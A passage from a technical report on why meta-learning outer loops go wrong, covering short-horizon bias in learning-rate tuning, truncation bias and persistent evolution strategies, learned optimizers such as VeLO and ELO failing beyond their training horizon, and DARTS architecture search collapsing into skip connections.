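Once the steep direction is near its floor, raising the rate slightly brings a gain in the shallow direction and a cost in the steep one. Per unit of learning rate, they are approximately

$$\text{gain}=T\,h_2^2A_2\,e^{-2\alpha h_2T},\qquad \text{cost}=\frac{h_1^2\sigma_1^2}{(2-\alpha h_1)^2},$$

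where T is the horizon and A₂ is the starting value. At T = 100 the gain is at most 0.1 and the cost is at least 0.25, so a lower rate scores better. At T = 2,000 and a rate of 0.05, the gain is about 1.6 and easily outweighs the cost. But for any given rate, the gain peaks at T = 1/(2αh₂) and then shrinks, because eventually the shallow direction has little error left to remove. After that, longer runs call for lower constant rates.

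So the direction of the bias depends on where the error lies during the short test. Early in training, when distance from the optimum outweighs noise in the directions that a short run can improve, a short horizon favours learning rates that are too high. Once noise dominates those directions and most of the remaining distance lies in directions too shallow to improve in time, it favours rates that are too low. Most of Wu and colleagues' second experiment fell into the second case, because each five-step test began from a partly trained network.

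Large language models provide many examples of the upward bias, though over much longer runs. In *Scaling Optimal LR Across Token Horizons*, Bjorck, Benhaim and colleagues (2024) trained models of several sizes, varying the peak learning rate and the amount of text, measured in tokens (word fragments). For a model with 50 million parameters, the best peak rate was 0.00154 for 25 billion tokens, 0.00061 for 100 billion and 0.00021 for 400 billion. Even the shortest of these runs took about 50,000 steps, closer to the last two rows of the table than the first three. By extrapolating from much shorter runs, they also estimated that Meta's seven-billion-parameter Llama-1 had trained with a rate more than 2.5 times too high.

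Bordelon and Mori (2026), in *Theory of Optimal Learning Rate Schedules and Scaling Laws*, derive the same downward trend for a solvable model with a whole spectrum of curvatures. At a constant rate α, the excess loss after a long run of T steps behaves like

$$(\alpha T)^{-(a-1)/b}+\frac{\sigma^2\alpha}{m},$$

where m is the size of the mini-batch, b describes how quickly the curvatures fall off, and a describes how the task is spread across them. The first term is the remaining distance and the second is noise. A longer run reduces only the first, so the best constant rate falls as T grows, in proportion to T^{−(a−1)/(a−1+b)}. With a = 3.5 and b = 5, for instance, a run eight times as long needs half the rate. The formula applies to long runs from a fresh start, so it doesn't contradict the low rates that Wu and colleagues found with short tests on partly trained networks.

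A short test can also miss the benefits of starting with a low learning rate. Language models usually train with a warmup, during which the rate climbs to its peak. Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*, found that at high peak rates a longer warmup could start worse and finish better. Their best 128,000-step runs used warmups of 30,000 to 50,000 steps. A short comparison would tend to favour a faster warmup, and so higher rates early on.

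They explain this with a quadratic that has no noise. If the learning rate α times the curvature h is just below 2 in some direction, each step overshoots the minimum and lands almost as far away on the other side, so the error in that direction shrinks very slowly. During a warmup, the learning rate passes through lower values at which the same error shrinks quickly. Progress in shallow directions is slower during the warmup, but further training can make up for that. The theorem about greedy choices without noise does not apply here, because the lasting error is in the steep direction and the outer loop controls only the length of the warmup.

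### Changing what the short run measures

Wu and colleagues saw two ways to make short horizons safer: reduce the noise, or even out the curvature. They also showed that simply hiding the noise doesn't work. When they ran each five-step test on a single mini-batch, the outer loop chose very high rates and training became unstable, because large steps that fit one batch can spoil the network for the others. (A recommender system from 2026 whose outer loop also chose very high rates comes up under language-model agents.)

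Bae, Vicol and colleagues (2022), in *Amortized Proximal Optimization*, kept the single mini-batch and looked only one step ahead, but added penalties to the score for changing the network's predictions on other examples and for moving its weights too far. They report no short-horizon bias in practice. On CIFAR-10, a large network trained with momentum reached 95.50% accuracy with this method, compared with 93.46% for the best fixed rate and 95.98% for a decay schedule designed by hand. However, they chose the strengths of the penalties by a grid search over training runs, so the method still used information about long-run performance.

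Reducing the noise itself seems to help, at least at extreme settings. *Anytime Pretraining* (2026) tested language-model training with an impractically large batch and found that a constant learning rate with weight averaging generally beat a standard decaying schedule on runs longer than the usual compute-optimal length. The quadratic model predicts this, since there is less reason to lower the rate when there is little noise.

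Another option is to end every candidate's run at a low learning rate before scoring it. In the two-direction example, 100 steps at 0.5 followed by 100 steps at 0.05 leave an excess loss of about 0.46, whereas 200 steps at 0.05 leave 0.50. The score now ranks 0.5 above 0.05, which is the right order for a long run, but the test takes twice as many steps. Wu and colleagues found similarly that adding 50 steps of decay before the measurement shifted the preference towards higher rates in their larger quadratic.

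Even with decay, some short tests are unreliable. Bordelon and Mori found that when the learning rate decayed to zero, the best starting rate stayed roughly constant across horizons for an image classifier but fell as runs grew longer for a small language model. The shape of the schedule also matters. *WSqD* (2026) proposes a schedule whose best peak rate stayed at 0.0015 for runs between 15,000 and 60,000 steps, while the best peak rate for a common alternative fell.

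Building a learning-rate schedule one stage at a time is also risky. In *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025) divided a language model's training into 16 intervals and tested 4,842 schedules in which the rate could only stay the same or fall. The best schedule for a short run was never the opening part of the best schedule for a longer one, so a search that kept the best schedule at each stage and extended it would have missed the optimum.

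Short runs are most informative when designers study how the best setting changes with run length, instead of copying the best setting from a short run. This works because people know which quantity to extrapolate. Bjorck and colleagues fitted a curve to the best learning rates for 25, 50 and 100 billion tokens and used it to predict the best rates for up to 800 billion. For the 50-million-parameter model, the predictions were within about 15%, while reusing the best rate from 100 billion tokens at 800 billion was off by more than 250%. Similarly, Topollai and Choromanska used fits to the first 32,000 steps to choose warmups for 128,000 steps. The resulting losses were within about 0.003 of the best measured loss, compared with about 0.014 for the fixed 1,000-step rule.

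That is harder when the learning rate is implicit in a more complicated rule. Grosse expects the same bias in any outer loop that can express a learning rate, even indirectly, for example by rescaling the matrix that some optimizers use to correct for curvature. Adagrad, a hand-designed optimizer, has no explicit schedule, but its steps shrink over time because it divides by the square root of a growing sum of past squared gradients. A learned optimizer's weights could encode a similar decay in step size, and a meta-objective with a short horizon would reward this even if the outer loop computed every gradient exactly, without truncation.

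## Learned optimizers run for longer than they were trained

A learned optimizer can fit its training horizon in many more ways than a single learning rate can. People also tend to run it well past that horizon, because meta-training on runs as long as users need usually takes too much compute. Many learned optimizers then stall or diverge. One explanation is that the outer loop exploited the horizon by finding a rule that does better within it but worse afterwards. Another is that the later steps never affected the score, so the rule's behaviour there is as arbitrary as any network's response to unfamiliar inputs. Researchers also had to deal with a third possibility, that the outer loop was computing its gradient incorrectly.

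### What the optimizer receives and returns

Huang and colleagues describe a common design called small_fc. For each weight of the model in training, it takes in 39 numbers. Alongside the kinds of input that Metz and colleagues' smaller network receives, such as the gradient and its running averages, they include several measures of how large recent gradients have been, both for that weight and for its row and column in the weight matrix. Eleven of the numbers encode the step count n, each as tanh(n/τ − 1) with a different time scale τ between 1 and 100,000. Two hidden layers of 32 units turn all this into a direction d and a magnitude m, and the weight changes by

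$$\Delta w=-0.001\,d\,e^{0.001\,m}.$$

The network has about 2,400 parameters and applies the same ones to every weight, so an optimizer trained on tiny models can also run on large ones. The two factors of 0.001 keep the optimizer's first steps small. Metz and colleagues used the same factors in 2019 and found that without them an untrained optimizer took steps of about size 1, far larger than those of any known optimizer.

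A long run could go wrong because the step-count inputs reach values that never occurred in meta-training. In meta-training runs of up to 2,000 steps, the input with τ = 10,000 only moves from −0.76 to −0.66, but by step 50,000 it is almost exactly 1. This is probably not the whole explanation, because Metz and colleagues' optimizer did nearly as well without the step count, although they compared the two versions on runs of the usual length.

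### Truncation bias

The clearest case of miscalculation is Metz and colleagues' experiment with tuning Adam's learning rate. They always simulated complete runs of 10,000 steps, but computed the outer gradient over segments (truncations) of various lengths. With short segments, the outer loop lowered the rate from a near-optimal 0.001, but with segments of 1,000 or 10,000 steps, it raised the rate and the outer loss fell. Six configurations of the outer optimizer all showed a similar bias.

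The error arises because a segment's gradient treats the weights at the start of the segment as fixed. A higher rate early on may leave every later segment with a better starting point, but no segment's gradient includes that benefit. In Metz and colleagues' runs, the first segments pushed strongly for a higher rate, while the later segments, which were much more numerous, pushed weakly for a lower one.

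The two-direction bowl from the previous section shows the same reversal. Suppose the objective is the average loss over 2,000 steps and the current learning rate is 0.2. The derivative of the objective with respect to the rate is about −0.29, so a higher rate would help. When the derivative is computed in 50-step segments, it is about +0.28. Noise in the steep direction adds roughly 0.3 to both derivatives. Progress in the shallow direction contributes −0.60 to the true derivative but only −0.02 to the segmented one, because nearly all of its benefit comes in later segments. An outer loop that followed the segmented gradient would lower the rate to about 0.03 and raise the average loss from 0.40 to 0.48. The best constant rate is about 0.39, which gives an average loss of 0.37.

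This closely resembles short-horizon bias, and *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies* (Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein, 2021) uses the two names for one problem. The two differ in their objective. Here the objective covered all 2,000 steps, and the lower rate scored worse on it, which makes this fault (b), a misestimated objective. It would also be wrong to say that the outer loop was optimizing some other objective, because, as Metz and colleagues point out, truncated gradients need not be the gradient of any function.

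### Exploding gradients and how to avoid them

The obvious remedy is to use longer segments, but the outer gradient can then explode because it includes a product of factors, one for each step. If each step stretches some direction by just 1%, 10,000 steps stretch it by a factor of about 10^43.

These huge gradients reflect real jumps in the objective. Metz and colleagues ran gradient descent with momentum on a curve with two valleys. With low momentum it settled in the first valley, and with slightly more it continued into the second, deeper one. With more still, it swung between them before settling. After many steps, the final loss therefore jumped almost vertically at certain momentum values. A small neural network behaved similarly when they trained it with Adam at 100 learning rates between 0.1469 and 0.1484. With all the randomness held fixed, the runs produced very different networks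 within 40 steps.

Evolution strategies handle this by smoothing the objective. They replace the score at θ with the average score of randomly perturbed copies of θ, and estimate the slope by comparing opposite perturbations:

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{2\sigma^2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\epsilon_i\,\big[L(\theta+\epsilon_i)-L(\theta-\epsilon_i)\big].$$

Here ε is the random perturbation, σ² its variance and N the number of pairs. The method needs only the scores, so it involves no long product. The smoothed objective differs slightly from the original because it favours rules whose close neighbours also work. Metz and colleagues combined this estimate with an ordinary gradient of the smoothed objective, giving more weight to whichever was less noisy. The ordinary gradient's variance was about five orders of magnitude lower than the other estimate's early in meta-training, but about twenty orders of magnitude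 higher by the end.

Evolution strategies are slow when every outer update requires a complete inner run. Applying them to segments of the run brings back the truncation bias, because all the perturbed copies start each segment from the same weights. Vicol and colleagues introduced persistent evolution strategies (PES), in which each copy instead continues from its own weights. Each copy draws a new perturbation for every segment and keeps a running total of its perturbations.

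Two segments are enough to show why this works. The loss in the second segment, L₂, depends on the perturbations in both. Ordinary evolution strategies multiply L₂ by ε₂ alone, which measures only what θ does within the second segment. PES multiplies it by the total:

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\epsilon_1+\epsilon_2)\,L_2(\theta_1+\epsilon_1,\ \theta_2+\epsilon_2)\big]\approx\frac{\partial L_2}{\partial\theta_1}+\frac{\partial L_2}{\partial\theta_2},$$

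where θ₁ and θ₂ are the same parameters, labelled by the segment in which they act. The first term on the right is the part that truncation discards. Vicol and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased for the smoothed objective. It has some costs. The running total gets noisier as segments accumulate, and if θ changes in the middle of a run, the current weights are partly the work of older versions of the optimizer. Small outer updates limit that second problem.

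PES removes bias from the gradient estimate but doesn't change the training horizon the designers chose. Even an unbiased gradient for runs of 2,000 steps contains no information about how the optimizer behaves at step 50,000.

### Long runs from 2016 to 2022

In 2016, Andrychowicz and colleagues published an optimizer that applied a small recurrent network to each weight. In an early test of long runs, Wichrowska, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (*Learned Optimizers that Scale and Generalize*, 2017) reported that it performed poorly on both new architectures and longer runs. Their plotted examples also changed the architecture or its activation function, so they don't show how much of the failure came from length alone.

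Wichrowska and colleagues trained their own optimizer on runs whose lengths were drawn from a distribution with occasional very large values. With their settings, the average run lasted about 12,750 steps. They then used the optimizer to train two large image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs usually sorted into 1,000 classes. It did about as well as tuned hand-designed optimizers for the first 10,000 to 20,000 steps, then stopped making progress. On one of the classifiers the loss settled near 6.5, compared with 6.9 for guessing evenly among 1,000 classes.

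The trouble therefore began at run lengths that meta-training had included, probably because the search tasks were small synthetic problems. The optimizer often solved them almost exactly early in a run, leaving little to learn from the remaining steps. Wichrowska and colleagues later added random noise to the weights to keep the tasks difficult, but the classifier that stalled at 6.5 used this newer version. They also computed outer gradients in segments, so truncation bias may have contributed. A meta-training run can last many steps without including anything like the late stages of training a large network.

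Metz and colleagues' 2019 optimizer did better. They gradually lengthened its unrolls from 50 to 10,000 steps, and later ran one version for 100,000 steps on tasks it had not been trained on. Training and test loss both stayed steady. Unlike hand-designed optimizers, it did not drive the training loss all the way down, which Metz and colleagues credit for the steady test loss. This version had been trained to lower the loss on validation data, so stopping short on the training data was arguably what its designers wanted, though it would have counted as stalling if they had wanted the lowest possible training loss.

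In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) avoided truncation by computing every outer gradient from complete runs. For most of meta-training, they drew run lengths evenly on a logarithmic scale from 200 to 20,000 steps, so half the runs ended before about step 2,000. The optimizer also receives the fraction of the planned run that it has completed. It trained faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on all 83 small benchmark tasks of 10,000 steps, and more than four times as fast on about half of them.

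At lengths of up to 100,000 steps the results were mixed. VeLO carried over well to some tasks, but on others the loss became unstable and sometimes rose for a while. Two repairs worked:

- The team summed the gradients from ten steps before each VeLO update, so that a run of 100,000 steps required only 10,000 updates. Training became more stable and reached lower losses.
- They continued meta-training with runs of up to 200,000 steps. This was expensive, but it removed the instability and greatly improved the long runs.

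The first repair left VeLO's own parameters unchanged. VeLO recovered on the same task when it made fewer updates, which suggests that the number of updates was the problem. However, summing ten gradients also reduces the noise in each update, which may have contributed to the recovery.

After the second repair, the problem appeared in longer runs instead. VeLO's performance relative to other optimizers worsened as runs approached 200,000 steps, and worsened further beyond that. On a network that predicts the energies of crystals, VeLO far outperformed a tuned baseline in runs of up to about 150,000 steps. In runs of 200,000 steps or more, it did worse than both the baseline and its own shorter runs.

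VeLO also depends on being given the right run length. Its loss typically drops sharply just before the planned end, whether that is step 1,000 or step 10,000. To test what happens when a user extends a run, the team split 20,000-step runs in two on 620 tasks. Continuing past the planned end without changing the planned length gave the worst final loss of all the methods in 52% of cases. Keeping VeLO's memory and increasing the planned length usually worked best, though a single uninterrupted run still beat that in 54% of cases.

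### Overfitting to small search tasks

Search tasks differ from real ones in more than run length. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) searched over short programs instead of network weights. They began with copies of AdamW, made random changes, and kept the programs whose trained models did best on validation data. Each test took at most 20 minutes on one chip. Their target tasks could be more than 10,000 times larger and take days on 512 newer chips.

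To check whether the programs would transfer, they also tried them on a task about 500 times larger than the search task. At some point in a search, the score on the search task kept improving while the score on the larger task got worse. This is meta-overfitting, fault (c). It began about 15% of the way through one search and about 90% of the way through another. Half of 50 searches overfitted early, and those that overfitted later tended to produce programs that transferred better.

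Their main countermeasure was to test programs on larger tasks. A program had to beat the baseline on a task ten times the size of the search task before they tried it on one a hundred times the size. They also simplified the programs that passed. By the end of a search, about 70% of the statements in a typical program had no effect on its output, and others could be removed without making it worse. One simplified program became Lion, which blends the current gradient with a running average of past gradients and uses only the sign of the result, so every weight moves by the same amount. Lion beat AdamW on many image tasks. On a language dataset of 1.6 trillion tokens, models trained with Lion matched the perplexity, a measure of prediction error, of models trained with Adafactor, another standard optimizer.

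VeLO's designers ran into the same problem. After about 17 days of meta-training, they noticed signs of overfitting in their evaluations and switched to larger tasks.

Searches still use short training runs, such as the 500-step runs in *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025). The optimizer evolved there keeps a running average of squared gradients with a decay rate of 0.936, so the average mostly reflects about the last 16 steps, compared with about 1,000 for Adam's usual setting. The paper suggests that the faster decay may suit short runs and that longer training needs investigation.

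### Starting runs from the middle

Lengthening every meta-training run takes a lot of compute, and restarting runs from scratch still gives the early steps more training. With Celo2's run lengths, only 23% of runs get past step 1,000 and fewer than 4% get past step 1,800. Late steps are also harder to learn from. Each depends on all the errors before it, so a half-trained optimizer often diverges at these steps and produces very large outer gradients, which can distort the outer optimizer's running averages for some time afterwards.

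In July 2026, Huang and colleagues proposed ELO (efficient long-horizon learning), a method that starts most runs partway through training. After each run, ELO finds the step with the lowest loss, beyond which training stalled or diverged, and saves the complete state at that step in a resume buffer. The next run starts from the saved state with probability 0.8, and otherwise from fresh random weights. Resuming repeatedly trains the optimizer on very late steps even though each continuation is short. The furthest run reached step 5,153 with a resume probability of 0.1, and step 91,221 with a probability of 0.9.

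The saved state includes PES's running totals, so the gradient estimates stay unbiased. But the buffer changes which steps count and by how much, so in effect it creates a new meta-objective with more weight on late training, as well as reducing the compute needed to optimize the old one.

When Huang and colleagues used the buffer alone, meta-training was unstable because the optimizer faced difficult late steps before it had learned to make reliable updates. They therefore added supervision from an expert, a hand-designed optimizer. At first the expert controls the inner run, and the learned optimizer is scored on how closely its updates match the expert's in direction (70% of the score) and size (30%). Control then shifts gradually to the learned optimizer, while the score shifts to the task loss. By the end only the task loss counts, so the learned optimizer can outperform the expert.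 The best expert for small_fc was AdamW, and the best for Celo2 was Muon, which treats each weight matrix as a whole.

Meta-training used tiny image tasks like Celo2's and took less than seven hours on one GPU. Huang and colleagues then trained two standard image classifiers on ImageNet for 50,000 steps. The table gives validation accuracy in percent.

| Optimizer | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
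| small_fc | 65.3 | 32.1 |
| small_fc, gradually longer runs and imitation | 71.9 | 67.7 |
| small_fc with ELO | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| Celo2 | 75.8 | 75.9 |
| Celo2 with ELO | 76.1 | 76.4 |
| AdamW | 75.8 | 74.0 |

The weaker design gained far more than Celo2, which already worked well at this length. On language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters, Celo2 with ELO reached a lower loss than both AdamW and Muon. At 1.3 billion parameters, it still did better than AdamW and the original Celo2, but worse than Muon.

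Run length is unlikely to explain that loss, since all three language models trained for between 18,000 and 19,300 steps. The largest model was about ten times the size of the next, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimizers transfer less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed ones. They suggest larger meta-training tasks and better rules for scaling updates with model size. The win at 124 million parameters is slightly weaker evidence than it appears, because they chose the resume probability partly by its results on that model.

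An earlier version of the method, called LoLO, appeared at a 2025 workshop in *Towards Robust Unroll Generalization in Learned Optimizers*. Huang, Thérien and Belilovsky's poster gives results for optimizers that had a meta-training horizon of 1,000 steps and were run for 10,000. The basic version did worse than AdamW on two image tasks and narrowly beat it on a language task. Gradually lengthening the meta-training runs improved results on one task and worsened them on the other two. The version with a buffer and imitation beat AdamW on all three.

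### Exploitation or lack of practice

Longer meta-training should help whether an optimizer exploited its training horizon or simply wasn't trained beyond it, so an improvement doesn't show which was the problem. A better test is to compare the old and retrained optimizers within the original horizon. If the old one did better there by making later steps worse, the retrained one should lose some of that advantage.

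Huang and colleagues' tests of the resume probability come closest to measuring this. On an image task of 10,000 steps, a probability of 0.1 gave the lowest loss. On the 124-million-parameter language model, which trained for 19,074 steps, higher probabilities did better. These results suggest a trade-off between early and late performance, although the tasks differed in more than length. VeLO's loss drops sharply near the planned end of training, which shows that it fits its behaviour to the planned length. But its designers gave it that length and rewarded only the final loss, so they asked for this behaviour. A hand-designed schedule that lowers the learning rate towards a fixed end point has the same weakness when someone extends the run.

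Overall, insufficient meta-training explains more of the evidence, which favours the faulty-measurement view. VeLO's difficulties moved from beyond 20,000 steps to around 200,000 when its meta-training runs became ten times longer. Truncation bias can't have caused these difficulties, because VeLO's outer gradients came from complete runs. However, the faulty-measurement view has to cover more than the number of steps. Wichrowska and colleagues' long runs on easy tasks did not prepare their optimizer for ImageNet, and ELO's meta-training at late steps was not enough for it to beat Muon on a much larger model.

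On the incentive view, a longer horizon only makes the last counted step later. Training still rewards anything that improves the score by that step, whatever it does afterwards. VeLO's later failures fit this view, but they don't favour it over lack of practice. Stronger evidence would come from holding the horizon fixed and improving the outer loop. If the optimizer then did worse beyond the horizon, as happened with the learning rates in the previous section, exploitation would be the better explanation. Chen and colleagues' searches show a similar pattern across task sizes, with further search improving the score on small tasks and worsening it on large ones.

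These results give little support to the inner-objective view. An optimizer with its own goal should remain skilful beyond its training horizon and use that skill for something else, but these optimizers stalled, became unstable or diverged. Repair by retraining does not by itself refute the view, because retraining could also change an internal objective. This report later covers separate evidence from what researchers have found inside learned optimizers.

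## Architecture search that favours networks easy to train during the search

An outer loop that searches over architectures can also choose one that scores well but works badly. The best-studied example is differentiable architecture search, which Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018) introduced in *DARTS*. DARTS needed only a few GPU-days to find a good image classifier, whereas earlier searches had used 2,000 or more. But when DARTS runs for too long, it tends to fill the network with connections that compute nothing.

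### How DARTS works

DARTS designs a small module, the cell, and builds a network by stacking copies of it. A cell for image tasks has two inputs (the outputs of the two previous cells), four intermediate nodes, and an output that joins the nodes' results. Each intermediate node can receive data from both inputs and every earlier node, so there are 14 possible connections. Each connection has eight candidate operations. Four are convolutions, which slide small filters over the image. These filters must be learned, and the other operations have none. Two are pooling operations, which replace neighbouring values with their maximum or average. The last two are the skip connection, which passes its input through unchanged, and zero, which cuts the connection.

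Gradient descent can't make a choice between eight separate options. DARTS therefore places all eight on every connection and adds up their outputs in adjustable proportions:

$$\bar o(x)=\sum_{o}p_o\,o(x),\qquad p_o=\frac{e^{a_o}}{\sum_{o'}e^{a_{o'}}}.$$

Each operation o has an adjustable number a_o, and the softmax formula on the right turns these numbers into shares that add up to 1. The resulting network, called a supernet, contains every candidate architecture, and the candidates share its weights. For example, a given convolution has the same filters in every architecture that includes it.

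The search alternates between adjusting the architecture numbers a to lower the loss on validation data and adjusting the weights w to lower the loss on training data. At the end, DARTS keeps only the two strongest operations entering each intermediate node, taken from different sources and excluding the zero operation. That leaves eight operations per cell. The engineers then discard the weights, build a larger network from the cell (typically 20 copies instead of the 8 in the supernet) and train it from scratch.

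Liu and colleagues ran the search four times, trained each resulting cell for 100 epochs (passes through the data), and kept the best one. Their final network misclassified 2.76% of CIFAR-10 test images, about the same share as a network from an evolutionary search that used roughly a thousand times as much computation.

### What the search measures

The designers want a cell that performs well after it is selected and retrained. Their objective is the validation loss L_val(w*(a), a) from the first section, but a now describes a mixture of operations. The loss therefore measures the performance of the whole supernet, with weights fully trained for that mixture. To reduce compute further, the search does not finish training the weights before each change to a. It estimates the loss with the current weights, or with the weights after one more training step.

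If the best mixture leads to a poor cell even with fully trained weights, the objective is wrong, which is fault (a). If the search scores mixtures inaccurately because their weights are only partly trained, or settles on a mixture other than the best one, it has misestimated its objective, which is fault (b). In the survey *Weight-Sharing Neural Architecture Search*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2020) attribute the instability of these methods to the gap between the supernet and the architectures inside it, since optimizing the supernet well does not guarantee that those architectures are good.

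Liu and colleagues illustrate the misestimation with two made-up losses:

$$L_{\text{train}}=(w-a)^2,\qquad L_{\text{val}}=aw-2a+1.$$

Full training makes the weight w equal to the architecture parameter a, so the true objective is (a − 1)² and the best choice is a = 1. A search that looks ahead by one training step of size ξ instead settles at a = 2/(1 + 2ξ). With ξ = 0.5, that single step completes the training, and the search finds a = 1. With ξ = 0.025, it settles at about 1.9. Without any look-ahead, it settles at a = 2, where the fully trained loss is 1 instead of 0. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, DARTS without the look-ahead had a test error of 3.00%.

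### Cells full of skip connections

*Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (Zela, Elsken and colleagues, 2019) tested DARTS on four reduced search spaces. S1 allows two preselected operations on each connection. S2 offers a convolution or a skip connection everywhere, and S3 adds the zero operation to those two. These three spaces are parts of the original space and should have been easier to search. S4 offers a convolution or a harmful operation that replaces its input with random noise.

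DARTS mostly chose skip connections in search spaces S1 to S3, and in S4 it chose noise for five of the eight operations. The supernet's validation error fell throughout the search. But when Zela and colleagues extracted a cell every five epochs and retrained it, the cells became worse after a certain point.

They also built a space of only 81 architectures and trained all of them beforehand, so they knew which was best. DARTS came close to the best architecture, but at about epoch 40 it started to move away, while the supernet's validation error levelled off without getting worse.

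In *Stabilizing Differentiable Architecture Search via Perturbation-based Regularization*, Chen and Hsieh (2020) counted the operations without trainable parameters in cells from the same four search spaces. The table gives these operations' share of the cell and the retrained network's test error on CIFAR-10. Each error comes from the best of four searches. The partial-channel method sends only a random part of the data through the candidate operations during the search. A later part of this section explains the other repairs.

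| Search method | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS | 100%, 3.84 | 87.5%, 4.85 | 100%, 3.34 | 62.5%, 7.20 |
| Partial channels | 50%, 3.11 | 75%, 3.02 | 12.5%, 2.51 | 12.5%, 3.02 |
| Early stopping | 37.5%, 3.01 | 25%, 3.26 | 100%, 2.74 | 0%, 3.71 |
| Random perturbation | 12.5%, 2.78 | 37.5%, 2.75 | 12.5%, 2.53 | 0%, 2.93 |
| Worst-case perturbation | 12.5%, 2.73 | 12.5%, 2.65 | 12.5%, 2.49 | 0%, 2.87 |

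Cells with fewer such operations usually do better, but there are exceptions. In S3, DARTS and early stopping both produced cells with nothing but skip connections, yet their errors differed, at 3.34% and 2.74%. The count covers only the normal cells, so differences in the reduction cells, which shrink the image at two points in the network, may explain the gap.

Li, Ning and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the Robustness, Efficiency, and Diversity of Differentiable Architecture Search*, tested the role of skip connections more directly. In five runs of ordinary DARTS, test error closely followed the share of skip connections as the search went on. They then removed skip connections from the candidate operations and put them back by a fixed rule after the search. With this change, searching for longer stopped producing worse networks. This is good evidence that skip connections cause the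 collapse in the original space, but they can't be the only problem, because the collapse also occurs in S4, which has no skip connections.

Zela and colleagues compared DARTS with a random search, which drew architectures at random and compared them using a supernet's shared weights. The random search beat DARTS in S1 to S3 on all three image datasets they tried, but did worse in S4 on all three. The shared weights were apparently a poor guide to an architecture's quality in S4, which suggests fault (b).

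### Why skip connections win

One explanation is that skip connections make a network train faster. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Theory-Inspired Path-Regularized Differential Network Architecture Search*, prove that in a simplified, very wide network, each step of gradient descent multiplies the training loss by at most 1 − ηλ/4. Here η is the learning rate, and λ depends on the architecture:

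$$\lambda\ \propto\ \sum_{s}c_s^2\prod_{t<s}k_{t,s}^2,$$

where c_s is the share of the convolution between node s and the last node, and k_{t,s} is the share of the skip connection from node t to node s. The shares of the earlier convolutions do not appear at all. Halving the skip shares into a node with three incoming connections reduces that node's term by a factor of 64.

The theorem gives only an upper limit on the loss, so Zhou and colleagues also ran an experiment. They built eight-cell networks from convolutions and randomly replaced 0%, 37.5% or 62.5% of the convolutions with skip connections. The networks with more skip connections converged faster.

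Under this explanation the fault is (b), since speed would not matter if the search compared fully trained weights. But the skip connection's advantage should then shrink as the weights become better trained, whereas the collapse gets worse with longer searches. This may be because an early lead compounds. As the skip connection's share grows, the convolution's share shrinks, and so do the gradients that train its filters.

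Another explanation is that a skip connection competes with the other operations but also helps gradients pass through the supernet, which makes the supernet easier to train. *Differentiable Architecture Search with Random Features* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) credits this explanation to an earlier variant, DARTS−. Suppose a connection ends with a share of 0.6 for the skip and 0.4 for a convolution. Together they form a residual block, a standard design in which a convolution adds corrections to its input. The selection step keeps only the operation with the larger share, so it keeps the skip and deletes the convolution that the skip was supporting.

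The DARTS− paper tested this by putting an adjustable multiplier on every skip connection in ResNet-50, a hand-designed residual network. Training drove the multiplier to 1 from any starting value. This points to fault (a), because a large skip share actually improves the supernet, so a better estimate of the supernet's loss would still reward it.

Zhang and colleagues' experiments also suggest that a supernet's performance is a poor measure of the cells it leads to. They varied which of the supernet's weights were trained and tested the resulting cells on NAS-Bench-201, a collection of 15,625 architectures with known accuracies. The supernets with trained convolutions performed best but led to the worst cells, worse even than those from a supernet with entirely random weights. The best cells came from a supernet that kept its convolution filters random and learned only how to rescale and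 shift their outputs. These cells reached 94.36% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.37% for the best architecture in the collection.

This resembles the learning-rate experiments in which a more thorough search did worse, but it is weaker evidence of fault (a) because freezing the filters changes what the search scores as well as how well it optimizes that score.

Zela and colleagues proposed a third explanation, that the supernet reaches a sharp minimum, where small changes to the architecture numbers greatly increase the loss. If a* is the mixture at the end of the search and ā is the cell after selection, then with the weights held fixed

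$$L_{\text{val}}(\bar a)\approx L_{\text{val}}(a^*)+\tfrac12(\bar a-a^*)^{\top}H(\bar a-a^*),$$

where H is the curvature of the validation loss with respect to a. The first-order term is missing because the gradient is zero at a minimum. Selection usually changes a by a lot, so high curvature can make it very destructive. Chen and Hsieh found that small changes to the mixture could cut the supernet's accuracy from over 90% to below 10%.

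Across 24 architectures in S1, the correlation between the largest curvature and test error was 0.867. Accuracy never dropped much at selection when curvature was low. If this explanation is right, the fault is (a), because the written objective scores the mixture and leaves out the selection step.

I think curvature is more useful as a sign of a problem than as an explanation of it. Engineers discard the supernet's weights and retrain the cell, so a loss of accuracy at selection may not carry over to the final network. Chu and Zhang (2020), in *Noisy Differentiable Architecture Search*, also found good cells despite high curvature. They note that curvature at one point is a poor guide to the wider area around it, and that selection usually moves the architecture well away from that point.

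Two further explanations start from the rule that all normal cells must have the same design. In *DARTS+*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) let the three stages of the network have different cells. The early cells contained mostly convolutions, and the last ones mostly skip connections, which let them reuse features from earlier layers. When all the cells must match, the skip connections favoured in the last cells can spread to the whole network.

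Liang and colleagues attribute this preference to overfitting. The supernet reached 99% accuracy on its training data, but only 88% on validation data for CIFAR-10 and 60% for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. As the weights overfit, features from the later layers become less useful on validation data than those from the earlier layers. That would be fault (a), since the written objective uses the weights that minimize the training loss, and training them more fully would increase the overfitting.

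*Λ-DARTS* (Movahedi, Adabinejad and colleagues, 2022) found the same difference between layers but explains the collapse differently. In its account, the gradients from different layers are almost perpendicular, so they don't cancel out, and the search can settle only where the softmax saturates. With two operations, the softmax multiplies the gradient by p(1 − p), where p is one operation's share. This factor is 0.25 when the shares are equal but about 0.01 when one share is 99%. The search therefore stops before it has minimized the validation loss, which is fault (b). Movahedi and colleagues added a term that rewarded agreement between the layers' gradients, which prevented the collapse in their tests.

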